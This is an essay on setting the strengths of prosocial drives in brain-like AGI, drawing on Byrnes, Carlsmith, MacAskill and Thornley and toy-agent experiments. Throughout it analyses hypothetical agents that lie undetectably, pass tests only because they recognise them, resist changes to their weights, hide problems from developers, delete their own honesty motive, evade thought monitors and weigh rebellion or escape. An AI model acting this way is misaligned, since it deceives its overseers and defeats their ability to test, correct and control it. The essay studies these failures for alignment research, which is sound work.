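Even then, the agent's behavior within the range might not be good. Suppose the agent thinks of telling people comforting lies, which scores 7.5 on its other motives and 6 for happiness. With the original drug and no limit, this plan wins whenever s is between about 0.42 and 0.61, and honest help never wins. In that range, sympathy affects the agent's behavior without taking over, as the optimist wanted, but the agent lies to people.

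The optimist's best evidence is that most people feel some sympathy, yet we don't force one another into machines that supply pleasant illusions. People also vary a good deal in how sympathetic they are, so the acceptable range of sympathy must be fairly wide for beings with human abilities. The pessimist suspects that humanity may be slowly heading for the machines anyway. No one has yet had the power to make everyone blissful at once, so we don't know what a person would do with it.

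Byrnes reasons similarly about his truth-seeking AGI, which might escape if it cared too much about the future but would neglect important questions if it cared too little. He tentatively expects that a level of concern in between would avoid both problems, because some people seem to have found that balance.

### When nobody could catch the agent

Approval Reward, which is supposed to keep sympathy in check, might work only while the agent can imagine getting caught. Byrnes's pessimist uses Byrnes himself as an example. Byrnes thinks he is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he feels tempted to say something untrue, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He imagines this because it is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent agent could think of lies that nobody would ever detect.

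Shame would then fail for the same reason as a penalty for only the lies that are detected. On this view, approval produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another. The pessimist adds that people behave badly when they are socially isolated or have unchecked power over others.

The optimist's example is Lee Kuan Yew, who had plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The example isn't very comforting, because Lee's government jailed some of its opponents without trial, and he never had anything like a superintelligence's power over everyone around him.

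The reply that appeals to pride is much better. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and an agent that cared about a cartoon character's opinion would gain nothing by trying to brainwash it. Byrnes also examines his own honesty. He dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident he is right. If he simply feared disapproval, the opposite would be true. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that he fears failing at this even in private.

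If pride took 5 points off the value of every lie, the agent would refuse to tell a lie worth 2 points even if it had no chance of being caught. But it would still tell one worth 6, and it would still mislead the technician with a true statement if it didn't count that as dishonest.

It might also need occasional contact with real people to stay accurate. The optimist hopes programmers could find whatever makes this necessary and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this, because without new reactions from people, the agent's old ones might lose their meaning as its ideas changed. Byrnes thinks some motives can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way, as when pride grows out of something the agent innately likes. He has never had such power, so his own honesty is weak evidence for this.

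He is more certain that the fear of getting caught is no substitute for kindness. A ruthless agent with that fear would just wait until it had a really good plan.

### Rejecting rogue options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion about conduct in an essay on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that the most important motives for safety are those that make an AI reject "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Perfect desires about the future would not be enough, because an AI with them would still have reason to take over the world to fulfil them.

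Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many strange desires to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it would always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but not necessarily enough. Its decision would also depend on how satisfied it was with its best permitted option, how much it disliked the steps involved in taking over, and how much it feared failure. The desire for more resources would be enough on its own only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI.

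Carlsmith wants concern for conduct to work as a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. He thinks such a filter can work even if the AI's concept of honesty is a little odd. He compares the AI to a program with a slightly strange concept of a cat, which can still recognize most photographs of cats. The strangeness would matter much more if the program tried to produce the most cat-like image possible.

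This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI's values must be exactly right, but ordinary photographs aren't selected to fool the program. The solar-cell agent's desire for the furnace leads it to search for plans that fool the filter, because a plan that the filter wrongly lets through can be the most rewarding one available.

Carlsmith counts this danger as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is deciding how much weight an AI should give to a motive such as its dislike of lying. If the dislike is too weak, a big enough prize will outweigh it, but if it is too strong, the AI may worry so much about accidentally lying that it becomes useless. He doesn't think absolute prohibitions would solve this.

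He would also restrict what the AI can do. If restrictions left the solar-cell agent with only 5 deceitful plans instead of 500, the chance of at least one getting past a 99-percent-accurate filter would drop from over 99 percent to about 5 percent. This makes his case fairly persuasive for AIs of intermediate ability, which are the ones he most wants to use for safety research. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to reject chances to seize power. Some of his optimism comes from how well language models have behaved in unfamiliar situations, and a brain-like agent might not behave as well.

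### Making rebellion a bad bet

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley would reduce the attraction of power itself. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) sets out their proposal to train AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In their main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The utility approaches 1 but never reaches it, no matter how much the AI owns. A guaranteed $40 has a utility of about 0.33 for this AI, and a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of about 0.32, so it takes the $40.

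Developers could then pay the AI to cooperate. Suppose a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning the universe and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, for an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that the developers will keep their word, an offer of about $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day if spread over time. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe in return.

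The scheme fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. It also requires the right amount of risk aversion, because an AI with too much would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394.

Byrnes raised a different objection in the comments on his July essay. Suppose a company asks a risk-averse superintelligence how to prevent another company's AI from killing everyone. The superintelligence can rebel, with a 50 percent chance of success. It can give advice that sounds good but won't work, and collect $500 before disaster strikes. Or it can give honest advice, which people might reject. If it is paid only when they accept, honest advice is worse for the AI than rebellion unless they accept it more than half the time. The AI may also prefer the advice that only sounds good to honest advice, because its eagerness for a quick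 $500, which was supposed to stop it from rebelling, also gives it a reason to tell people what they want to hear.

Thornley answered that the developers should pay the AI the $500 whether or not they follow its advice, as long as they don't catch it doing anything suspicious. If humanity survives and later approves of the advice, they should add a bonus. The AI would then get the same $500 for honest advice as for flattery, plus a chance of the bonus.

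Byrnes next worried that the AI would care very little about the bonus, and Thornley agreed. With $500, the AI already has 99.3 percent of its maximum utility, so it would not risk even a 1 percent chance of losing that payment to give better advice. Thornley suggested making the first payment almost unconditional and perhaps reducing it to $100, which the AI would still prefer to a 63 percent chance of successful rebellion. He also accepted that an AI trying hard to keep humanity alive might not be very good at it.

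This exchange fixes much of the proposal, but another of Byrnes's objections is harder to answer with payments. An AI that fears a rival will destroy it might decide that its best chance is to escape and deal with the rival itself. Thornley's payments discourage this only if escape looks risky, and it might not look risky to a superintelligence.

Critics of the forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs* also suspected that cautious AIs would wait until they were more likely to win. One suggested that bolder AIs might be preferable, since a failed takeover would give the world a clear warning. Thornley replied that developers could instead pay cautious AIs to reveal their real goals, which wouldn't depend on a takeover failing. In small experiments, he and his colleagues found that risk aversion learned with low stakes carried over to high stakes well but far from perfectly. He sees risk aversion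 as a failsafe to use alongside training for good motives.

A brain-like agent might need the failsafe applied to every drive. If the solar-cell agent had all the money it wanted but its curiosity reward kept rising with every new digit of π, it could still gain a lot by seizing the world's computers.

### When an agent would change its own motives

An agent that can't get around a motive might try to get rid of it. It could edit its own code, or steer its thoughts so that later rewards change what it wants. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes distinguishes wanting to obey the law from wanting to keep that desire.

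| | It wants to have this desire | It wants not to have it |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to obey the law | It protects the desire | It tries to remove the desire |
| It doesn't want to obey the law | It tries to create the desire | It stays as it is |

Developers would want to prevent the agent from changing itself in the top right case but allow it to in the bottom left.

Byrnes expects the two levels to agree by default. The main effect of wanting to obey the law is obeying it, so an agent that likes obeying the law will come to like wanting to obey it. The same is true of bad desires, which is one reason an agent might resist reprogramming.

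Desires about conduct may get less protection. Carlsmith's honest agent refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. By the same logic, it might not object to becoming a liar. Suppose the solar-cell agent could gain 50 task points over the next year by deleting its dislike of deceit. The edit deceives nobody, so it incurs no penalty. That makes it the nearest unblocked strategy, and the agent deletes the motive.

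In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes answers that a plan to stop being corrigible would score very badly on keeping humans in control, though he concedes that the agent might stop being corrigible by accident. Developers could also give the agent a desire to stay honest. The agent would then protect its honesty from its other motives, but it might also resist developers who tried to correct a mistake in its idea of honesty.

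In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes notes that people often want candy but wish they didn't, or dislike homework but wish they liked it. He thinks these wishes come mostly from Approval Reward, which responds to what people think about themselves, so they want to have desires that would impress friends and idols who could read their minds. When people reflect, they can scheme against the urges they don't approve of.

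An agent with Approval Reward might do the same. If it felt ashamed of having let the town go cold, it might work to weaken its curiosity and strengthen its concern for people. But if it came to admire researchers who thought such concern was sentimental, it might work to get rid of that concern. A strong motive the agent was ashamed of could therefore be less secure than a weak one it was proud of. Byrnes expects agents with Approval Reward to change considerably as they reflect, perhaps more than people do, because they will have more ways to alter themselves. He expects agents without Approval Reward mostly to get better at pursuing the desires they already have.

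Approval Reward could also make correction easier. People generally accept that their goals will change, and they often admire open-minded people. An agent that took pride in being open to correction would have less reason to defend its current goals. In a footnote to his July essay, Byrnes says he thinks agents built on his plans would keep their motives if the plans worked at all, but he admits he hasn't considered this very carefully.

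The timing may be the hardest part. Early in training, the agent's motives are more or less random, but it isn't capable enough to interfere with the process that changes them. Later it will be capable enough, and developers have to hope that by then it wants the process to continue. Byrnes calls this a "terrifying handoff". If the agent becomes able to interfere before it wants the process to continue, it may lock in whatever motives it has then.

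*Corrigibility Transformation* addresses this problem with a method for changing nearly any goal so that the agent accepts updates without performing worse. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. But a brain-like agent would have to learn the transformed goal gradually, like any other goal, and it might become able to resist correction before it had finished learning.

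## Setting the strengths and testing the result

At the furnace, the solar-cell agent asks first only if its prosocial weight is above 4.5. That threshold comes from invented scores, and developers of a real agent would have to find its threshold by experiment. Researchers have started doing this with very simple agents. They give an agent a reason to care about another agent, vary how much that reason counts, and see how the agent behaves.

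### A robot, a cat and nine batteries

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot to judge its actions partly by imagining itself in another's place. The robot learned to estimate

β × (value to itself) + (1 − β) × (value it would expect in the other's place)

Here β is the robot's selfishness. At 1 it cares only about itself, and at 0 only about the other.

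In the first experiment, the robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it survived, up to 500. When the two collided, the one above or to the right injured the other. Less selfish robots injured fewer cats, but they learned more slowly and survived less well. The selfish robots had an advantage because nothing else in the room could hurt them once they had injured the cat. A developer who looked only at the survival score would have picked the most selfish robot.

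In the second experiment, the robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1, the next 0.9, and so on. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total value divided by the sum of both totals. If the robot takes six batteries and the human three, their totals are 4.5 and 2.7, so equality is 5.4 ÷ 7.2 = 0.75. Equality was highest at a selfishness of 0.5. At 1 the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the human, which shows that a prosocial weight can be too high even in a small simulated world.

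The robot relied heavily on its programmers, who wrote the code that swapped its position with the cat's, even when the cat was out of its sight. The robot also assumed that others like what it likes. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into the wall, whereas a cat would not. The solar-cell agent might make the opposite mistake. Because it has no body to get cold, it could imagine itself in the unheated town and feel no discomfort. In that case, no weight on its prosocial drive would make it leave the heating on.

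### How much caring it takes to share food

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, modelled an experiment in which monkeys could pass food through a mesh. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Each is either full or hungry, and a full agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry at each step. The agent tries to keep down

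D = D(self) + w × D(partner)

where D is about 0.05 for a full agent and 3 for a hungry one. Yoshida and Man tested w = 0 and w = 0.5, with and without letting the agent see whether its partner was hungry.

Agents with w = 0 rarely shared, even when they could see the partner's hunger. Agents with w = 0.5 kept both animals fed, but those that couldn't see the partner's state passed food far more often than necessary. Those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry. In two larger worlds, where agents had to carry the food or rescue a partner who could no longer move, agents that could see the partner's need again rarely helped unless they also cared about the partner.

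The test was easy, though. A full agent that passes its food takes a 10 percent risk of going hungry, which raises D by about 0.3 on average. Leaving its partner hungry raises D by about 2.9w. Over a single step, sharing is better when w is above 0.1, so the tested weight of 0.5 was about five times what the agent needed. Yoshida and Man tried no other positive weight, so their results don't show how helping changes as the weight rises.

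In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent had to infer its partner's hunger from an "expression", a set of five numbers. The agent first learned to read its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. In a corridor world with w = 0.5, pairs survived for an average of 2,100 to 2,800 steps. When the agent could read the expressions but had no reason to care, pairs survived for about 350 steps. When it cared but had never learned to read them, pairs survived for 1,100 to 1,600. Poor perception can thus remove much of the benefit of a well-chosen weight. The method also depended on both agents having the same expressions, which a person and an AGI would not.

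Sanyal (2026) varied the weight in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*. Part of the partner's hunger again counted as the agent's own. In a one-step test, the agent started with an energy level of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent ate its only food when the weight was below about 0.91 and gave the food away above that. Sharing left the agent at 0.54 instead of 0.79 and its partner at 0.44 instead of 0.19.

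Sanyal then put the food at one end of a corridor and the partner at the other, and tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When living and moving used little energy, the agent delivered food at every weight from 0.25 up, but when they used more, it didn't help at any weight. Giving the agent false information about its partner's energy also stopped it from helping.

The right strength was therefore 0.91 in one task and at most 0.25 in another, and in a harsher version of the second task no tested strength was enough. A developer who saw the agent fail there might keep raising the strength when the obstacle was the time and energy a rescue required. If that developer later used the agent in an easier task, the strength could be far too high. Sanyal's programs are tiny and their partners passive, so these values mean little for an AGI. But there's no obvious reason why a single strength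 would work any better across more complicated tasks.

### Caring about an agent that doesn't care back

The partners in these food experiments couldn't take advantage of anyone. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where partners can exploit each other. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both do and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Each agent weights the other's points by λ and its own by 1 − λ.

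When its partner cooperates in a given round, cooperating is worth 3 to the agent and refusing is worth 5 − 5λ, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 0.4. When its partner refuses, cooperating is worth 5λ and refusing is worth 1, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 0.2. An agent with λ = 0.5 will therefore cooperate whatever its partner does. Over ten rounds with a completely selfish partner, it would score 0 points and its partner would score 50.

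The simulations showed the same pattern. Two agents kept cooperating when both cared enough about each other, but when one cared much more, the selfish one exploited the other. Predicting the partner better did not make up for caring about it too little. Planning further ahead made agents much more cooperative with a partner that returned favors, and slightly less cooperative when they expected little in return. The same weight on caring can therefore lead to different behavior after an agent becomes a better planner.

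Albarracin and colleagues also found that the apparent boundary between cooperation and refusal depended on the path they took in changing the weights. Developers who find a safe minimum by gradually raising a weight therefore can't assume that behavior will change back at the same point when they lower it.

It isn't clear that developers should want the solar-cell agent to stop caring about people who take advantage of it, since they may want it to protect selfish people too. Developers have more reason to guard against other AIs. A rival company's agent could falsely report suffering to get the furnace, and a higher prosocial weight would make the trick work better.

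### Copying the human strength

Another way to choose a weight is to measure it in people. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) converts published data on interpersonal guilt into a reward weight of 1.118. In a lottery game based on a human experiment about responsibility for others, agents with this weight chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, compared with 48.4 percent for people. They matched people more closely than selfish agents or agents with a guilt weight of 1 did.

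This gives developers a starting point based on human behavior. But it copies how often people made the safe choice, which was less than half the time, and developers may want a different standard. The agents also had to match people in only one short game. If an AGI had a stronger curiosity drive than people do, a guilt term set at human strength would do less to offset that curiosity.

A single prosocial weight may also be too crude. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), the reward has separate weights for harmful side effects (α) and for empathy (β):

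total reward = (task reward − α × side effects + β × empathy) ÷ ((α + β)/2)

Suppose a plan with no task reward scores 3 for empathy because it delights the engineer, and 2 for side effects because it chills the town. The numerator is +4 with α = 1 and β = 2, so the agent goes ahead, but −5 with α = 4 and β = 1, so it doesn't. Developers can thus make harming people count for more than pleasing them, but this gives them another number to set. Dividing by the average weight keeps the reward from growing as the weights rise, but doesn't change which plan scores highest.

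### Right goals, wrong weights

A weight that works for a weak agent may fail in a more capable one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with nine faulty reward functions in four simulated environments. They trained agents of different abilities on each faulty reward and scored them on the true one. Some of the faults were misweightings, where the designers list the right goals but get their relative importance wrong. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true goals might be short journeys and gentle acceleration, which saves fuel. The faulty reward might give too little weight to gentle acceleration.

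More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward fell suddenly as ability increased. Misweighting was only one of the three kinds of fault, so weights alone can't explain the result. But simple arithmetic shows how a wrong weight could cause such a drop.

Suppose the true penalty for a journey is its length in minutes plus twice the number of hard accelerations, but the programmers count each hard acceleration as only 0.5. At present, journeys take 30 minutes with 5 hard accelerations, for a measured penalty of 32.5 and a true penalty of 40. A more aggressive way of driving involves 12 hard accelerations. If the agent can finish the journey in 27 minutes that way, the measured penalty is 33 and it keeps driving gently. If it becomes slightly more skilful and can finish in 26 minutes, the measured penalty is 32 and it switches.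 The true penalty then jumps from 40 to 50, and the programmers would have seen no sign of this in the earlier results.

### Testing an agent that wants to pass

Developers of a brain-like AGI could test a range of prosocial weights, much as Sanyal did. They might train five copies with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, give them the same simulated dilemmas, and choose a weight well inside the range where the copies behave well. The dilemmas would have to vary in difficulty, in what the agent stands to gain, and in how other agents treat it.

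This could work for agents too simple to know that they are in a test. But suppose the copies are more capable, and only those with weights of 8 and 16 would leave the town its heating outside the test. If none of them recognizes the simulation, the other three fail and the developers learn which weights are safe. If they all recognize it, all five may pass, because even a copy that cares little about people would rather behave well for a week than be retrained. The sweep would then seem to show that every weight is safe. Since a high weight makes the agent slower at designing solar cells, the developers would have a reason to choose a weight of 1, which is the least safe.

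Byrnes's proposal to use trial and error to find the right time to switch off curiosity has the same weakness, because more tests don't help if the agent recognizes all of them. Developers could instead adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used on language models, and train two copies of the agent to hold opposite beliefs about whether anyone is watching. A large difference in behavior would be a bad sign. However, the deception might be hard to maintain in an agent that keeps learning about the world and is good at noticing inconsistencies.

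Even an honest agent can pass the tests by luck. If it does something terrible in one situation out of 10,000, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 random tests without an incident. It may also change after testing. Byrnes compares developers to parents, who often shape how their children behave at home, but whose children then move to a distant city and settle into habits that suit them better. He thinks a brain-like AGI's character after years in the real world will depend much more on its innate drives and on that world than on its early training environment, except for any early desires that the agent manages to lock in.

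Byrnes doesn't claim to have a testing plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says his favored approach is very far from a finished plan, which would list its assumptions and include a way to test each one.

### Changing the weights of a running agent

If developers can't be sure of choosing the right weight in advance, they might adjust it later. With a separate Thought Assessor for each drive, a new weight takes effect immediately. Byrnes thinks this will be a critical safety feature and compares it to the steering wheel of a car.

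The separate scores would also help developers see which drive was behind a plan, even if the plan was too complicated to follow. But Byrnes says he isn't entirely sure how to use this ability to steer an AGI, because it's much harder to see where an AGI is heading than where a car is.

The agent might also resist changes to its weights. With a wellbeing weight of 1, it scores running the simulations overnight at 7 and waiting until morning at 5. Suppose its developers want to raise the weight to 2, which would make it wait. The agent judges this proposal using its current weight, so it expects to lose 2 points every night, or 200 points over 100 nights. If the penalty for interfering with its developers is 50, it will interfere to avoid the larger loss.

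An agent that cares more would have the same problem in reverse. With a weight of 2, it scores the simulations at 3 and waiting at 5, so lowering the weight to 1 would also lose it 2 points a night by its present standards. It would resist a thief who wanted to make it callous, but also developers who had discovered that a weight of 2 made it refuse urgent repairs.

Smaller steps might meet less resistance. Raising the weight from 1 to 1.4 doesn't change this decision. At 1.4, the agent scores the simulations at 5.4, so it would lose only 0.4 points a night from a further rise to 1.6, which would make it wait. That is 40 points over 100 nights, less than the penalty for interfering. But this works only if the agent doesn't foresee the later steps, and a good planner would probably guess them after the first. A very capable agent would need to want the correction, or at least be strongly averse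 to tampering with its own motives.

If developers change a drive's weight whenever they see something they dislike, an agent that values its current motives has a reason to hide such things from them. Developers could make this less likely by adjusting weights on a schedule or in response to evidence the agent can't easily influence, but they would then react more slowly to real problems.

### Signs that the agent is torn

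It would help if developers knew when the drives were in conflict. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a fairly simple program could watch an AGI's thoughts and notice when its learned preferences no longer fit the situation. He suggests four possible signs:

- A Thought Assessor becomes very uncertain. The honesty assessor might think a statement to the technician could be anything from −5 to +5.
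- Assessors that usually agree start to diverge. A plan might score well for helpfulness and terribly for following human norms.
- The agent's estimate of a plan keeps flipping between better and worse than expected. It might like the overnight plan while picturing the results and dislike it while picturing the town.
- The agent's model of the world settles on an explanation that it would normally consider very unlikely, which suggests that it is confused.

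Albarracin and colleagues found that behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied more over time near the boundary between cooperation and refusal. In an AGI, frequent switching might similarly mean that a weight was close to a point where the agent's choice would change. This offers some weak support for watching how behavior fluctuates.

These signs would miss some of the worst cases. When the agent misleads the technician with a true statement, its honesty assessor may wrongly rate the statement as honest with high confidence, so no warning appears. An agent that has learned never to picture the town won't feel torn about it either. A badly overweighted drive could even make the agent seem unusually calm, because no other drive comes close to outweighing it.

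False alarms would be common too. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 harmless plans and 10 harmful ones in a year, and the alarm goes off for 1 percent of the harmless plans and 90 percent of the harmful ones. Developers would get 109 alarms, only 9 of them for harmful plans. Checking 109 plans is manageable if people can understand them. Byrnes thinks understanding what a conflict is about will be much harder than noticing it, because an AGI's thoughts may be far less readable than a photograph that an image classifier labels with low confidence.

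To make them a little more readable, he suggests adding thousands of assessors purely for monitoring, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary. Developers could then see that a plan was related to "electricity", "secret" and "winter". These assessors would not influence the agent's actions. That seems wise, because an agent that got a lower score whenever the monitor detected "secret" would learn to think about secrets in a way the monitor didn't detect.

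### When in doubt, don't

Whenever the monitor detects a conflict, the simplest response is for the code to make the valence negative, so the agent drops the thought and tries another.

The hard part is choosing how much doubt should trigger the rule. In the following example, the agent again thinks of 10,000 useful plans and 10 harmful ones in a year, and a stricter rule blocks more of both.

| Level of caution | Useful plans it carries out | Harmful plans it carries out |
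|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 0.1 (one every ten years) |
| Medium | 4,000 | 1 |
| Low | 8,000 | 5 |

Going from high to low caution gives developers 16 times as much useful work and 50 times as many disasters. They would notice the extra work on the first day. At the medium level, there's about a 78 percent chance that the first three months would pass without a harmful plan. A developer could easily take those months as evidence that the caution was unnecessary and turn it down again.

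Competition makes this worse, because a company that chooses low caution gets its solar cell years before one that chooses high caution. Byrnes expects pressure to replace controlled AGIs with mostly controlled ones and then with slightly controlled ones. He also expects agents with ruthless and selfish drives to replace those with generous ones. A prosocial weight that makes an agent turn down profitable plans is also a kind of caution, so a company under competitive pressure might lower it too.

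One commenter disagreed with Byrnes about commercial pressure, arguing that frightening AI systems sell badly and that companies lose money when their products fail. This is a fair point about failures that customers can see. Another commenter replied that reassuring customers and regulators is different from building something they have no reason to fear. An agent that passed every inspection while waiting for a chance to seize power would look safe and effective to customers.

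Developers could try to get the safety while losing less work. When the alarm goes off, the code could pause the agent and ask people to score the plan, though that would need much better tools for reading the agent's thoughts. Or the agent could want to ask for clarification whenever it was unsure, as a considerate employee does. It could then use all its intelligence to explain the problem, and it would get better at recognizing which doubts mattered.

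Byrnes objects that the rule was supposed to protect people if the agent's motives were wrong, but wanting to ask is itself a motive, and it could go wrong in the same unfamiliar situations. The agent would have to decide what to do if its supervisor was drunk or confused, and whether a leading question counts as asking. I think developers would do better to keep a crude automatic stop for the most dangerous kinds of plan, such as those involving the agent's own code, and rely on the agent's judgment for the rest. They would lose less of the agent's useful work and have less reason to turn the stop off.

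### Learning from differences between people

Billions of people already have prosocial drives alongside other ones, in slightly different proportions. Byrnes plans to study personality because he believes much of it comes from innate drives and reflexes that are stronger in some people than in others. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he compares the genetic settings behind those strengths to an AGI's source code, and an adult's character to the trained agent. If he could work out which settings produce people who are honest and respect others' wishes, developers would have something to aim for.

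This would be much more informative than a sweep in a toy world, because people live for decades, plan well, and face real temptations. Some also get away with bad behavior for years before anyone finds out, so the evidence includes deception that a short test would miss.

But it's hard to work backwards from a character to a set of drives. Suppose, as a simplification, that a person's honesty score is twice their dislike of confusion, plus their wish for approval. Someone with 3 for dislike of confusion and 1 for wish for approval scores 7, and so does someone with 1 and 5. A questionnaire might not distinguish them. If nobody could discover a lie, the wish for approval might stop mattering, and their scores would fall to 6 and 2. An AGI built like the second person would be much more dangerous. Researchers would therefore need to study how people behave in situations that separate the drives,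 such as when they are sure they are alone.

Culture and upbringing complicate this further. Byrnes accepts that people from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and that extreme neglect in childhood does terrible damage. Two people with identical drives could therefore develop quite different motives, and an AGI's childhood would be more unusual than either person's.

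Human variation also covers a limited range. A programmer can multiply a drive by 1,000, which no combination of human genes is likely to do, and can give an AGI far more artificial neurons than a brain has room for. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and by all accounts kind, with William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor and later promoted eugenics. He would hesitate to extend even a clear pattern far beyond human intelligence. Personality research could help developers choose which drives to combine, and perhaps their rough proportions, but they would still have to find out whether those proportions stayed safe in a much more powerful AGI.

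### What psychopathy can show about a missing drive

Psychopathy seems like a useful natural experiment for developers, since psychopaths seem to lack the drives that make other people kind. Byrnes, who usually calls them sociopaths, thinks that both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are very weak in them. If he is right, they resemble Yoshida and Man's agents that could see their partners' hunger and ate the food anyway. Psychopathy would then be evidence against the idea that an AGI will become kind just by living among kind people.

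Psychopathy is a messy experiment, however. Byrnes thinks it involves chronically low arousal, which makes people bored and eager for thrills, and he attributes psychopaths' laziness and impulsiveness to this. An AGI without prosocial drives would not necessarily have low arousal. It might be patient and hard-working, so we can't expect a callous AGI to reveal its callousness through carelessness just because psychopaths get into trouble that way.

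Other drives may vary too. Byrnes suspects that many psychopaths care little about being admired but a great deal about dominating people, and he thinks the desire to dominate comes from a separate drive. A developer couldn't tell from their behavior how much of the harm came from their lack of kindness and how much from the desire to dominate. An AGI with neither kindness nor a desire to dominate might leave people alone until they got in the way of something it wanted, such as a solar cell.

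He also thinks psychopathy may arise from an unlucky combination of ordinary traits that each vary from person to person. That would fit the idea of drives with adjustable strengths better than a single broken part. It would also make psychopaths a poor model of an agent with a prosocial weight of exactly zero.

Byrnes notes that people who can't feel pain are often surprisingly careless about injuries, although they know the damage will matter later. Knowing why something is bad evidently doesn't always replace an innate dislike of it. He doesn't expect the same of AGIs, which could be much better than people at acting on long-term plans. A capable AGI without pain might look after its hardware very well because it needs the hardware, but it wouldn't always have the same reason to look after people.

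Even if psychopathy did show exactly what goes wrong without a prosocial drive, developers couldn't conclude that adding one would fix the problem. People without the drive may be cruel, and those with it may usually be decent, but developers can't infer from this how an agent would behave if its prosocial drive were five times as strong as a human's, or if the drive were of human strength but the agent's curiosity were a hundred times ours.
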